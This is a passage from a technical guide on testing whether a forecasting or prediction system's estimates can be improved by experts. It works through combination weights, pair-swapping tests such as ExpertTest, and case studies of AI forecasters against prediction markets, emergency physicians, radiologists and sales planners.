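As before, p is the system's estimate, q the expert's and Y the outcome. Moving the system's estimate a share w of the way towards the expert's means adding w times the correction q − p. The best multiple of any correction is its average product with the system's error, divided by the correction's mean square, so the best share is

**w = E[(Y − p)(q − p)] / E[(q − p)²]**

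This is the combination weight. If it is zero, the expert adds nothing to the mixture, and if it is 1, the expert's estimate should replace the system's. The best mixture lowers the system's mean squared error by the weight squared times the mean squared disagreement:

**gain = w² · E[(q − p)²]**

Here is a small example with four events:

| Event | System | Expert | Outcome | System's error × disagreement |
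|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 × −0.2 = 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.10 |

The products average 0.01 and the squared disagreements average 0.04, so w is 0.25. The gain is 0.25² × 0.04 = 0.0025, which lowers the system's Brier score from 0.185 to 0.1825. The expert gets a quarter of the weight despite being less accurate than the system, with a Brier score of 0.205.

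Testers who have only average scores can still find the weight, as long as they also know the mean squared disagreement:

**w = 1/2 + (system's mean squared error − expert's) / (2 × mean squared disagreement)**

In the example, this gives 0.5 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.25 again. An expert who is exactly as accurate as the system gets a weight of one half, unless the two always agree. A less accurate expert still gets positive weight if the difference between the expert's score and the system's is smaller than the mean squared disagreement.

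### Checking the weight on other cases

The best mixture can't do worse than the system on the cases used to calculate the weight, because giving the expert a weight of zero was one of the options. It will nearly always do slightly better, even if the expert was guessing. With n independent cases, the gain from luck averages roughly the system's mean squared error divided by n. For a system with a Brier score of 0.2 and 100 cases, that is 0.002. If the expert was guessing, applying the same weight to new cases will make the score about 0.002 worse on average than the system's own.

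Testers should therefore calculate the weight on one set of cases and score the mixture on another. If they have too few cases to split, they can use the *leave-one-out* method, which scores each case with a weight calculated from all the others. Either way, they should keep together any cases that share an outcome. Otherwise the weight will depend partly on the outcomes used to score the mixture.

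A positive weight doesn't always mean that the expert knows anything about the individual cases. The system in the earlier example forecasts 90% or 10% when the true frequencies are 80% and 20%. An "expert" who answers 50% every time would still get a weight of 0.25, because moving a quarter of the way to 50% turns 90% into 80%. To rule this out, testers can first use the Mincer–Zarnowitz line to correct the system's general bias, then check whether the expert improves the corrected forecasts.

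A weight of zero can also be misleading. Suppose that adding an expert's forecasts to the system's improves accuracy for children and reduces it equally for adults. The best single weight for the expert may then be zero, even though the expert's forecasts for children are useful. Testers can check for this by calculating separate weights for groups they chose in advance.

### Bridgewater's forecaster and market prices

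Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater ran this kind of test on their AIA Forecaster in 2025, with prediction-market traders as the experts. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens trades between zero and a dollar, and the team treated that price as the traders' probability. The team required the two weights to be between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and scored the mixtures by the leave-one-out method.

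One set of questions was the part of ForecastBench that comes from forecasting platforms. The other, harder set covered politics, economics and technology, and came from *liquid* markets (those with plenty of trading). The researchers asked for forecasts at five dates while each of these markets was open.

| | ForecastBench market questions | Liquid markets |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 76 | 1,610, on 322 markets |
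| System's Brier score | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Market price's Brier score | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Mixture's Brier score | 0.079 | 0.106 |
| Weight on the system (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Weight on the price (95% interval) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |

On the liquid markets, the system was clearly not efficient relative to the traders. Moving its forecasts two thirds of the way to the market price would have lowered its Brier score by 0.020. The traders were more accurate than the system, but the price wasn't efficient relative to the system either, since moving the price a third of the way to the system's forecast would have lowered the price's score by 0.005.

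These figures fit the formulas above. The weights and scores imply that the system and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points, and a difference that large gives gains of 0.020 and 0.005. Luck in fitting the weight can't explain much of the gain, because it would contribute only about 0.0003 even if each market counts as a single case. But the intervals are probably too narrow if the researchers resampled forecasts individually, since the five forecasts for each market share an outcome. Leaked outcomes would also inflate the system's weight, although the team's audit of another question set found few leaks.

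The ForecastBench result appears to favor the system but is inconclusive. Mixing the market price into the system's forecasts made its score worse, which suggests that the traders had nothing to add. With only 76 questions, though, the interval for the price's weight runs from zero to more than a half, so the data are also consistent with traders who had a lot to add. Some of these platforms don't use real money, so their forecasters may be a weaker comparator than traders on liquid markets.

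The system had probably also seen the market price. Its score of 0.075 matches the score Alur and colleagues report for a version that received the price, while a version without it scored 0.085. If the system did see the price, the result shows that it used the price well, but not that it would have known what the traders knew if it hadn't seen the price. Such a system could be efficient relative to traders and still make worse forecasts if the market closed.

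Other tests of language models against market prices have given mixed results. *ForecastGym* (2026) averaged the forecasts of four language models and blended this average with the market price, giving the models either 20% of the weight, a figure from an earlier study, or 50%. Across all the forecasts, the Brier score was 0.199 for the price alone, 0.200 for the blend with 20% on the models, 0.205 for the even blend, and 0.224 for the models' average alone. These scores imply that the best weight on the models was close to zero, so on these questions the price encompassed the models' forecasts.

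Including market prices doesn't always improve a combined forecast, however. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared a prediction market on US flu with FluSight's ensemble, which pools forecasts from many models. The market ranked at the 17th percentile of individual FluSight entries. The best mixture of the market and the ensemble gave the market no weight, which suggests that its prices contained no useful information the ensemble lacked.

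*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets where people bet on which words will come up in a company's earnings call. Combining a language model's forecast with the market price improved predictions, even though the model had seen the price.

### Forecasters who have seen a strong estimate

Experts who see the system's estimate before they forecast usually move towards it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who saw a recommendation gave it 55% to 65% of the weight in their final forecast, whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

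This makes the combination weight hard to interpret. Suppose the expert in the four-event example sees the system's forecasts and moves 60% of the way towards each one. Every disagreement shrinks to 40% of its former size, and the combination weight rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The expert now seems to deserve most of the weight despite having learned nothing about the events. The gain is still 0.0025, because the larger weight exactly offsets the smaller disagreement. Gains are therefore safer to compare than weights when some experts saw the system's forecasts and others didn't. But the gain will also change if experts move by different amounts in different cases, and they can lose useful information by moving towards the system where they were right.

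An expert who copies the system's estimate gets the same score as the system and leaves no disagreement to test. This problem arises on ForecastBench, where forecasters in the main competition see a market price for each market question, usually one from about ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best language model on these questions, mostly copied the price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

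Some models would have scored better by copying the market price they were given. Alur and colleagues point out that the best model in the original ForecastBench study scored 0.109 on market questions (lower is better), although its prompt included a price that scored 0.096. A good score on such questions is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a forecaster has added anything to the price.

### Comparing ForecastBench entries with the price

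In August 2026 Dominus, the pseudonymous analyst, used ForecastBench's public data to compare its entries with the market price. For each of 527 entries, Dominus subtracted the price's Brier score from the entry's, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate how much of the difference could be due to luck. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

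The Forecasting Research Institute's posts support most of Dominus's description of the scoring, including the use of the market's errors to measure difficulty. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the published rating is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% earns a 50. This formula converts Dominus's figure for the superforecasters into their published rating of 75.6.

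According to slides from ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark scored market questions against the crowd's current forecast until the outcome was known. That rule would reward copying the crowd, but Dominus avoids this by using only resolved questions.

Dominus found in the public code that the difficulty adjustment uses the price on the day forecasts are due, and says the institute confirmed this for the main competition. The institute's own posts don't specify the day.

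Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price "they were handed", but the test used a price about ten days fresher. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the fresher one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that always copied the older price would therefore score about 0.0076 worse, and with enough questions could end up among the 442. Some of those entries may have matched or beaten the older price. The fresher price is still a fair standard for efficiency relative to traders, since it reflects what traders knew when the forecasts were due.

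Dominus also compares the leaderboard entries with the older price. Copying that price would have earned a rating of about 70.9 in August, and 204 of the 273 entries were at or below that level. This count doesn't account for luck, but it is consistent with what happened when the institute ran its own models with and without the price. Their typical rating was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, so seeing the price helped a lot, but the models would have done better by copying it.

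Two forecasters came close to showing a lead over the fresher price. Cassi AI's system led by 0.022 in Brier score, with a p-value of 0.004 before correction, and the superforecasters' median led by 0.017, with a p-value of 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because others had already named them in July's argument over whether AI had caught up with superforecasters.

That argument works well for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark in 2024, before any of the outcomes. It is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention in July because it was doing well on the same leaderboard. If the superforecasters' lead is real, the market price is not efficient relative to them, since a forecaster who beats the price always gets more than half of the weight when the two are combined.

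The other entries may still add something to the price even if they score worse than it does. Bridgewater's system did worse than the price on liquid markets and still received a third of the weight when the two were combined. Dominus's analysis tests accuracy, and most entries fail. Finding out which of them could improve the price would require calculating a combination weight for each entry, which is possible because the forecasts are public.

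### Combining forecasts without a track record

Every weight discussed so far depends on past outcomes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask how people can use an AI's forecasts when they don't know how good the AI is. They start with the human forecast and look for a guaranteed way to improve it using the AI's.

Their rule takes the AI's forecast, removes the part that one could predict from the person's forecast, and adds a small multiple of the remainder to the person's forecast. They prove that some multiple will reduce the mean squared error if two conditions hold. The AI's forecasts must have a known minimum covariance with the truth (covariance measures how far two quantities move together), and the AI's errors must not be positively correlated with the person's.

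If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee needs a stricter condition:

**largest possible covariance of the errors < smallest possible covariance of the AI's forecasts with the truth × share of the variance in human forecasts that is noise**

For example, if the covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth is at least 0.5 and noise makes up 30% of the variance in the human forecasts, the covariance of the errors must be below 0.15. These conditions aren't needed when a track record shows people how the two forecasts relate to the truth. They can then use anything the AI's forecast adds, however correlated the errors are.

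Byun and Wilder measured these correlations for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini using human forecasts from ForecastBench and predicted effects in 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

They then tried several prompts that might make the AI's forecasts more useful to people. One told the model to predict the errors people would make and offset them. This reverses the efficiency test, since the AI is trying to predict the direction of human errors. On ForecastBench, the correlation rose to 0.995, so the model's errors became even more like those of the people it was meant to correct.

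The ForecastBench numbers look odd, though. Byun and Wilder report a mean squared error of 0.514 for the human forecasts, when answering 50% every time would give 0.25. A prompt that asked for contrarian reasoning also cut the model's error from 0.451 to 0.216, a surprisingly large improvement. Coding the outcomes backwards would produce both results, although there may be another explanation.

Even a correctly measured correlation of 0.96 between two forecasters' errors could leave plenty of room to improve by combining their forecasts. Suppose they face events that each have a 50% chance, and each forecaster independently answers 40% or 60% at random. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96 because most of each error comes from chance in the outcome, which they share. Yet the best combination weight is one half, and averaging removes half of the error that isn't due to that chance. The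 combination weight avoids this problem because it depends on how the forecasters disagree, and the shared error cancels out when their forecasts are compared.

The survey experiments are more informative. People's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.00524 after the best rescaling. Combining them with the AI's ordinary predictions by the cautious rule reduced this to 0.00510. Telling the model to predict and offset human errors made its own predictions more accurate, but the combined error was 0.00520, so they helped people slightly less than its ordinary predictions did. The contrarian prompt raised the model's own error from 0.0285 to 0.0351 but made the correlation with human errors negative, at −0.338. The combined error fell to 0.00490, about 6% lower than people's error alone.

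## Comparing cases that look alike to the system

Combining forecasts works best when experts give numbers on the same scale as the outcome, but often they don't. An emergency doctor, for example, either admits a patient or sends them home. Other experts give probabilities that are all 30 points too high, and a simple mixture might give these little weight even if the experts can tell which patients are sicker. Regression can correct for the scale, but testers then have to choose a formula for how the system's inputs affect the outcome. They can avoid both problems by finding cases that look the same to the system and checking whether experts can tell them apart.

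### Swapping forecasts within pairs

Alur and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, called ExpertTest, in their 2023 paper *Auditing for Human Expertise*. It has five steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Score the experts' forecasts on the paired cases, for example by total squared error.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two forecasts, so that each patient gets the forecast meant for the other. Then score the shuffled data.
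4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. Count how often the shuffled data score at least as well as the real data. That share is the p-value.

If the doctors know nothing about two identical-looking patients beyond the inputs, which patient got the higher forecast is a matter of luck, and swapping the two forecasts makes no difference to the score on average. If the doctors know more, swapping will usually make the score worse.

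Here is an example with five pairs of patients. An outcome of 1 means the patient fell ill. Swapping the two forecasts in a pair changes the pair's squared error by twice the difference between the forecasts times the difference between the outcomes.

| Pair | Doctor's forecasts | Outcomes | Change in squared error if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 0 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.6, 0.9 | 0, 1 | +0.6 |
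| C | 0.9, 0.5 | 1, 0 | +0.8 |
| D | 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 0 | −0.2 |
| E | 0.8, 0.6 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Pair E can't affect the result, because both patients fell ill. The other four pairs have 16 possible arrangements. Only one, swapping only D, scores better than the real data. Including the real arrangement, 2 of the 16 score at least that well, so the p-value is 0.125. (The published version breaks ties by a coin toss, which makes p-values slightly smaller.) Four useful pairs are too few to show much, since even a doctor who put all four in the right order would get a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06.

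Lowering all of the doctor's forecasts by 0.3 would leave every change in the table the same. Halving the forecasts would halve every change, and the p-value would still be 0.125. The test can therefore detect knowledge in forecasts that score poorly on ordinary measures. Alur and colleagues simulated their earlier example, in which the outcome is X plus U plus noise and only the expert sees U. The expert's mean squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33. With 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, ExpertTest detected the expert's extra information 94% of the time.

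### Why loose matches cause false alarms

Suppose a tester can't find identical patients and pairs a 40-year-old with an 80-year-old. Any doctor who knows that risk rises with age will give the older patient the higher forecast, and will usually be right. Swapping the two forecasts then makes the score worse, so the doctor seems to have information the system lacks, even if the doctor used only the patients' ages, which the system was also given.

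Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can happen. The chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen significance level, plus a small allowance for the limited number of shuffles, plus a penalty for imperfect matching:

**penalty = 1 − (1 − ε)^L**

L is the number of pairs, and ε describes the worst match. If experts with no extra knowledge would put a pair's two forecasts in one particular order 60% of the time, that probability is 0.1 away from 0.5, so ε is at least 0.1. If the inputs are identical, ε is zero. The penalty grows quickly with the number of pairs. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.001, the penalty is 0.095, so a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time could give them nearly 15% of the time.

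More pairs provide more evidence but require accepting worse matches. In one simulation, 500 cases had three inputs each, and the expert knew nothing beyond those inputs. Forcing all the cases into 250 pairs produced a false alarm in every run. Testers should therefore check how similar the two cases in each pair are, and drop the worst matches, before looking at the p-value.

### Matching on the system's own estimate

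Matching on inputs tests whether experts know something that no algorithm could learn from those inputs. To test one particular system, testers can pair cases that received the same estimate from it, even if the inputs differ. Suppose a model estimates a 40% risk for each of two patients, and a doctor can tell which one is more likely to fall ill. The doctor can then propose raising one estimate and lowering the other, the kind of correction that the efficiency hypothesis rules out.

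This version is usually easier to run, because matching on a single number takes far fewer cases than matching on nine or ninety. But it can't detect a bias that affects everyone with the same estimate, so testers need to check calibration separately.

Exact matches may still be scarce if the system reports estimates to several decimal places. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) describes a swap test for cases where testers can assume that one quantity tends to rise with another. Suppose doctors' forecasts tend to rise with the system's, and the system gives two patients 40% and 45%. A doctor who gives the 45% patient the higher forecast may be relying on the same facts as the system, but one who repeatedly ranks such pairs the other way, and is usually right, must be using something else.

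### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues ran ExpertTest on 3,617 patients who came to one of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians decided whether to admit each patient. Guidelines recommend using the Glasgow-Blatchford Score for this decision. It measures risk from 0 to 23 based on nine characteristics, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient fainted. Patients who score 0 or 1 can generally go home.

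The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, which they defined as needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
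| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians look inaccurate mainly because they admitted almost anyone who might be in danger. The rule of admitting everyone with a score above 0 caught as many adverse outcomes as they did and was no more accurate. But a hospital that judged only by the share of correct decisions would prefer several of the other rules to its physicians.

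ExpertTest shows that the physicians knew something the score didn't include. A pair of patients counts only if the physicians admitted one and sent the other home, and only one had an adverse outcome. The physicians were right if they admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome.

| Pairs | Same nine inputs: right, wrong | p-value | Same score: right, wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5, 1 | 0.061 | 4, 0 | 0.043 |
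| 250 | 12, 1 | 0.003 | 11, 2 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 21, 2 | <0.001 | 21, 3 | <0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42, 2 | <0.001 | 36, 3 | <0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66, 4 | <0.001 | 71, 5 | <0.001 |

The 1,000 pairs with the same nine inputs are the most convincing because every pair matched exactly, whereas with 1,808 pairs, 265 did not. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs counted, but the physicians were right in 42 of them. The result holds no matter how much worse one thinks it is to miss a dangerous bleed than to admit someone needlessly, because each swap that matters either adds one mistake of each kind or removes one of each.

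The score rounds laboratory results into bands, so the physicians might have done better just by using the exact values. To check this, the researchers matched patients on the unrounded values. None of the pairs were identical, but the closest 1,000 were very similar, and the physicians were right in 36 and wrong in 6. Their advantage more likely came from talking to the patients. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them.

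Admission may also have caused some of the recorded outcomes. Admitted patients could have an urgent procedure immediately, while similar patients who went home counted only if they died or came back. A different specialist usually decided on procedures, and the data included returns to the same hospital system, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Some of the 42 correct pairs may therefore reflect what happened after admission rather than the physicians' foresight. When experts act to change the outcome, testers need a modified test, such as the one *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies to college advisers.

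### Groups that no model can split

Pairing identical cases becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with *algorithmically indistinguishable* ones. Testers choose a class of models, such as all decision trees at most three questions deep. They then divide the cases into groups within which no model in the class can predict who will have the outcome, meaning that the covariance between any model's predictions and the outcomes lies between −α and α for some small number α. Such a division is called a *multicalibrated partition*.

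Within a group, these models have almost nothing left to offer, so testers can check whether the experts do. If experts' forecasts vary with the outcomes, they contain information that the models missed. The main theorem says how much this is worth. Fit a straight line that predicts outcomes from the experts' forecasts within a group. For forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, the line's mean squared error satisfies

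**line's error ≤ any model's error − 4 · (covariance of forecast and outcome)² + 2α**

The gain term comes from ordinary regression. Using the experts' forecasts lowers the squared error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the forecasts, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most a quarter.

Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a group are ill, and no model can tell which. A doctor says "ill" for 35 of the 50 who are ill and 15 of the 50 who aren't. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the gain is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Giving every patient a 50% risk has a mean squared error of 0.25. Giving 70% to the patients the doctor calls ill and 30% to the rest lowers it to 0.21. If α were 0.01 instead of zero, the theorem would guarantee a gain of only 0.02 over the best model.

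Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied this to the bleeding patients. Sorting 2,893 of them by the nine inputs produced 669 groups of patients with identical inputs, most with only a handful of members. That was far too many groups to find out where physicians help, so the researchers used decision trees of up to three questions to build seven groups instead, then tested them on the other 724 patients.

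The physicians' decisions still carried information within these groups, but using them lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136. The researchers considered this improvement insignificant because the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped. Overlap is a poor test here because both scores come from the same patients, so the uncertainty in their difference is probably smaller than the separate intervals suggest. The best reading is that physicians know something the nine inputs leave out, but that using it may reduce the error by only about 5%.

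### Radiologists and eight X-ray models

Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared three radiologists with eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The models had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and the comparison used 500 new ones. The main task was to diagnose atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the researchers found no significant difference between the radiologists and the models.

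With only eight models in the class, it is easy to find indistinguishable groups, because patients who get the same answers from all eight belong together. In one group of 148 patients, or 29.6% of the total, every model answered "yes" for everyone. The radiologists recognised some of the healthy patients in this group:

| | Patients with the condition correctly identified | Patients without it correctly identified |
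|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

The researchers conclude that radiologists outperform all eight models on nearly 30% of patients. This is true by their measure, the correlation between answers and outcomes. But a model that gives everyone in a group the same answer has a correlation of zero within that group, so the radiologists only had to do better than chance.

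Counting correct diagnoses gives a less impressive result. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the models diagnosed 106 patients correctly. Radiologists 1 and 3 each diagnosed 107 correctly, and Radiologist 2 diagnosed 97. If a hospital had let one of these radiologists overrule the models for the whole group, it would have gained one correct diagnosis at best and lost nine at worst.

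The radiologists' answers are more useful as evidence for adjusting the system's estimates than as replacements for them. Among patients whom Radiologist 1 called positive, 79% had the condition, compared with 49% of those they called negative. Giving each patient the matching figure, instead of 72% for everyone, would lower the group's Brier score from 0.203 to about 0.187.

Even this may overstate what radiologists could add to the models. The researchers grouped patients by the models' yes-or-no answers, but a model might have been 95% sure about one patient and 60% sure about another. Those confidence levels may already contain some of the radiologists' information. The diagnosis counted as correct was also the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so the three may have been better at predicting their colleagues' opinions than at finding collapsed lungs.

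Radiologists also added information on a sizeable minority of patients for two of the four other conditions in the study. Results for the remaining two looked similar, but the sample was too small to be sure. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a comparable result for several image-recognition models, where human decisions and every model each added information that the other lacked.

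### Private information or better reasoning

Experts can do well on these tests because they have *private information*, meaning facts about the case that the system never received, as in the blood thinner example. They can also do well by *reasoning better* from facts that the system did receive.

Experts' private information and their better reasoning both count against the system's efficiency, but they call for different remedies. If experts have private information, a hospital can keep asking them or find a way to record what they know, but a better algorithm using the old inputs won't help. If they reason better from the same inputs, a better algorithm might make their corrections unnecessary.

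The choice of test determines which of these it can detect:

| Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| Match cases with identical inputs | Private information, since no amount of reasoning can separate identical facts |
| Match cases with the same estimate | Either |
| Use groups that no model in a class can split | Either, though a richer class leaves less room for better reasoning |
| Repeat either of the last two, but show experts only the system's inputs | Better reasoning |

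A system can therefore pass a test that matches cases by input and still be inefficient. KataGo and its opponents see the same board, so no player could tell apart two positions that are identical to KataGo, and a test that matches positions by board can't reveal any inefficiency. But among the many positions where KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99%, players who know the ring attack can pick out the ones where it is about to lose. Matching positions by KataGo's estimate would reveal this.

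In the X-ray study, the radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information about the patients. If their advantage is real, they must have read the images better. A second experiment by Alur, Raghavan and Shah is harder to interpret. People looked at photos of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. An algorithm that combined small decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, while the best group of people was right 67.3% of the time. Yet among photos to which the algorithm gave similar estimates, people's guesses helped to predict the outcome.

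The algorithm received only 33 facts about each photo, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling, while people saw the whole photo. People might have noticed something outside those facts, or combined the facts in ways that small trees can't. To find out which, the researchers could give another group of people only the 33 facts. They could also give the algorithm the photos and see whether people still add anything.

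### Applying these tests to language models

Testers can rarely find cases that give a language model the same inputs, because nearly every question has different wording and a model with web search may read different pages each time. It is more practical to match cases by the model's estimate, for example by pairing forecasting questions to which a model gave the same probability, then swapping the superforecasters' forecasts within each pair. ForecastBench's public data may allow this for the models that answered the same questions as the superforecasters in 2024, although testers would have to avoid pairs that share a cause with other pairs. No one seems to have published such a test yet.

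The closest recent work, *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the content of a language model's answer helps predict its rating after accounting for length and other simple features. The method, CLEAR, first predicts ratings from the simple features alone and records the errors. It then links each answer to those with the most similar content and multiplies the errors of each linked pair. If content adds nothing to the prediction, the products average zero. If similar answers tend to have errors in the same direction, the products are mostly positive. Dividing the sum of the products by the square root of the sum of their squares gives a z-score. Liu and colleagues found that content helped predict both human quality ratings and the preferences of a language model acting as judge.

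Their study doesn't compare experts with a system, but testers could adapt the method for experts who write notes instead of giving numbers. The testers would predict outcomes from the system's estimates and check whether the predictions err in the same direction for cases with similar notes. If so, the notes contain information that the estimates miss. Language models might help identify it. *ComplLLM* (2026) fine-tunes them to find useful information that decision-makers have in written form but haven't used.

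## Letting experts edit or override the system

In many workplaces, experts already change a system's estimates before anyone uses them. Planners raise a sales forecast before a promotion, and doctors reject a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient. An expert who replaces the output *overrides* the system. The efficiency hypothesis covers these corrections, so a good record of them can be used to test it.

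### What to record

For every case, testers need the system's original output, the expert's edit, the reason for the edit and the outcome. If the software overwrites the original output, testers can't compare the system with the expert. The record should also distinguish cases the expert reviewed and left unchanged from cases nobody opened, because only the former reflect the expert's judgement. If experts pick their reasons from a short list, testers can later score edits marked "promotion next month" separately from those marked "looks too low".

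The testers then compare the squared error of the original outputs with that of the edited ones. This shows whether the experts' exact edits improved accuracy, but even edits that reduce accuracy on average can reveal an exploitable error in the original outputs.

Suppose the mean squared edit is 0.010, so a typical edit is about 10 percentage points, and the combination weight on the edits is 0.3. Applying a share k of every edit changes the system's mean squared error by

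**0.010 × (k² − 2 · 0.3 · k)**

The edits raise squared error by 0.004 when applied in full but lower it by 0.0009 at 30% strength, and any strength below 60% helps. A manager who only compared accuracy before and after the full edits would tell the experts to stop, even though they know something the system doesn't.

Full edits help only when the weight is above one half. Here, the earlier formula for finding the weight from average scores gives 0.5 − 0.004/0.020 = 0.3. Testers should check this weight on new cases.

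### Who decides which cases get edited

| Design | What it identifies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary overrides:** experts change whatever they like | The value of the changes experts make in ordinary work | Errors in cases the experts never opened |
| **Compulsory review:** experts must enter an edit or "no change" for every case in a random sample | What these experts can correct when they look at everything | Whether they would find the same errors under a normal workload |
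| **Random permission:** chance decides in which cases experts may override | The effect of allowing overrides on real outcomes | Useful information in overrides that do harm when applied in full |

The first two designs work well when the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome and testers can see the outcome either way. Random permission also works when the decision affects the outcome, because testers compare two groups of cases instead of two estimates for one case. If experts override the system in 10% of the cases where they are allowed to, and permission lowers the average error across all permitted cases by 0.001, then overrides lower the error by an average of 0.01 in the cases where experts make them, assuming that permission changes nothing in the cases they leave alone.

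In a more targeted version of this test, the expert enters an override first, and a coin toss then decides whether it takes effect. The comparison then includes only cases the expert wanted to change. Testers can do this only where both the system's output and the expert's override are safe to use.

Some companies have run field experiments on overrides. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) describes one at a car-parts retailer, and Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two at the online fashion shop Zalando, where managers can override a pricing algorithm. Both studies measure commercial results, but an override can raise profit without correcting any prediction, for example by clearing old stock.

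### Edits that point the right way but go too far

The largest body of evidence on voluntary edits comes from sales forecasting. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software produced each forecast from past sales, and planners could then change it. On average, the edits improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger edits tended to help more than smaller ones, and downward edits more than upward ones.

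*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper by the same team, gives the details for three manufacturers and a retailer. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Edits | Number | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1%, 39.6% | 20.2%, 17.6% | 66% |
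| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9%, 26.6% | 20.7%, 15.7% | 72% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1%, 64.9% | 21.2%, 43.2% | 49% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9%, 28.5% | 25.0%, 20.9% | 80% |

The manufacturers' upward edits are a real example of edits that contain information but reduce accuracy on average. Two thirds were in the right direction, yet the mean error rose by more than 10 points. At the median, the software's forecast was 9.8% too low and the edited forecast was 9.4% too high, so planners raised forecasts by roughly twice as much as they should have.

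Halving the experts' upward edits gave a lower median error than making no edits, but a higher mean error. On later data that the researchers had held back, the median error was 18.1% with half-size edits, 21.0% with no edits and 21.7% with full edits. Making no edits gave the lowest mean error, 32.3%, compared with 38.1% for half-size edits, because a few enormous mistakes still raised the mean a lot even when halved.

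The size of an edit was a rough guide to how much the planners knew. Among the manufacturers' upward edits, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Small edits mostly waste time, but banning the smaller half wouldn't reliably have improved accuracy on the held-back data.

The percentages somewhat exaggerate the advantage of downward edits. A forecast of 200 when 100 sell has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 100 when 200 sell has an error of 50%, so this measure favours lower forecasts. Downward edits also do better in the counts of edits made in the right and wrong direction, which don't have this problem.

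*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) overstates how much the manufacturers would have gained by banning upward edits. It says the average improvement would have been over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. The figure of 20 seems to be an average over the downward edits alone. Averaged over all 7,405 edited forecasts, as the 3.6 is, the improvement would have been about 9 points.

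They also explain why the retailer's upward edits look so bad. The planners were often working out how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than forecasting sales, so they might raise a sensible forecast from 500 to 550. Testers can avoid this confusion by asking for the forecast and the stock level separately.

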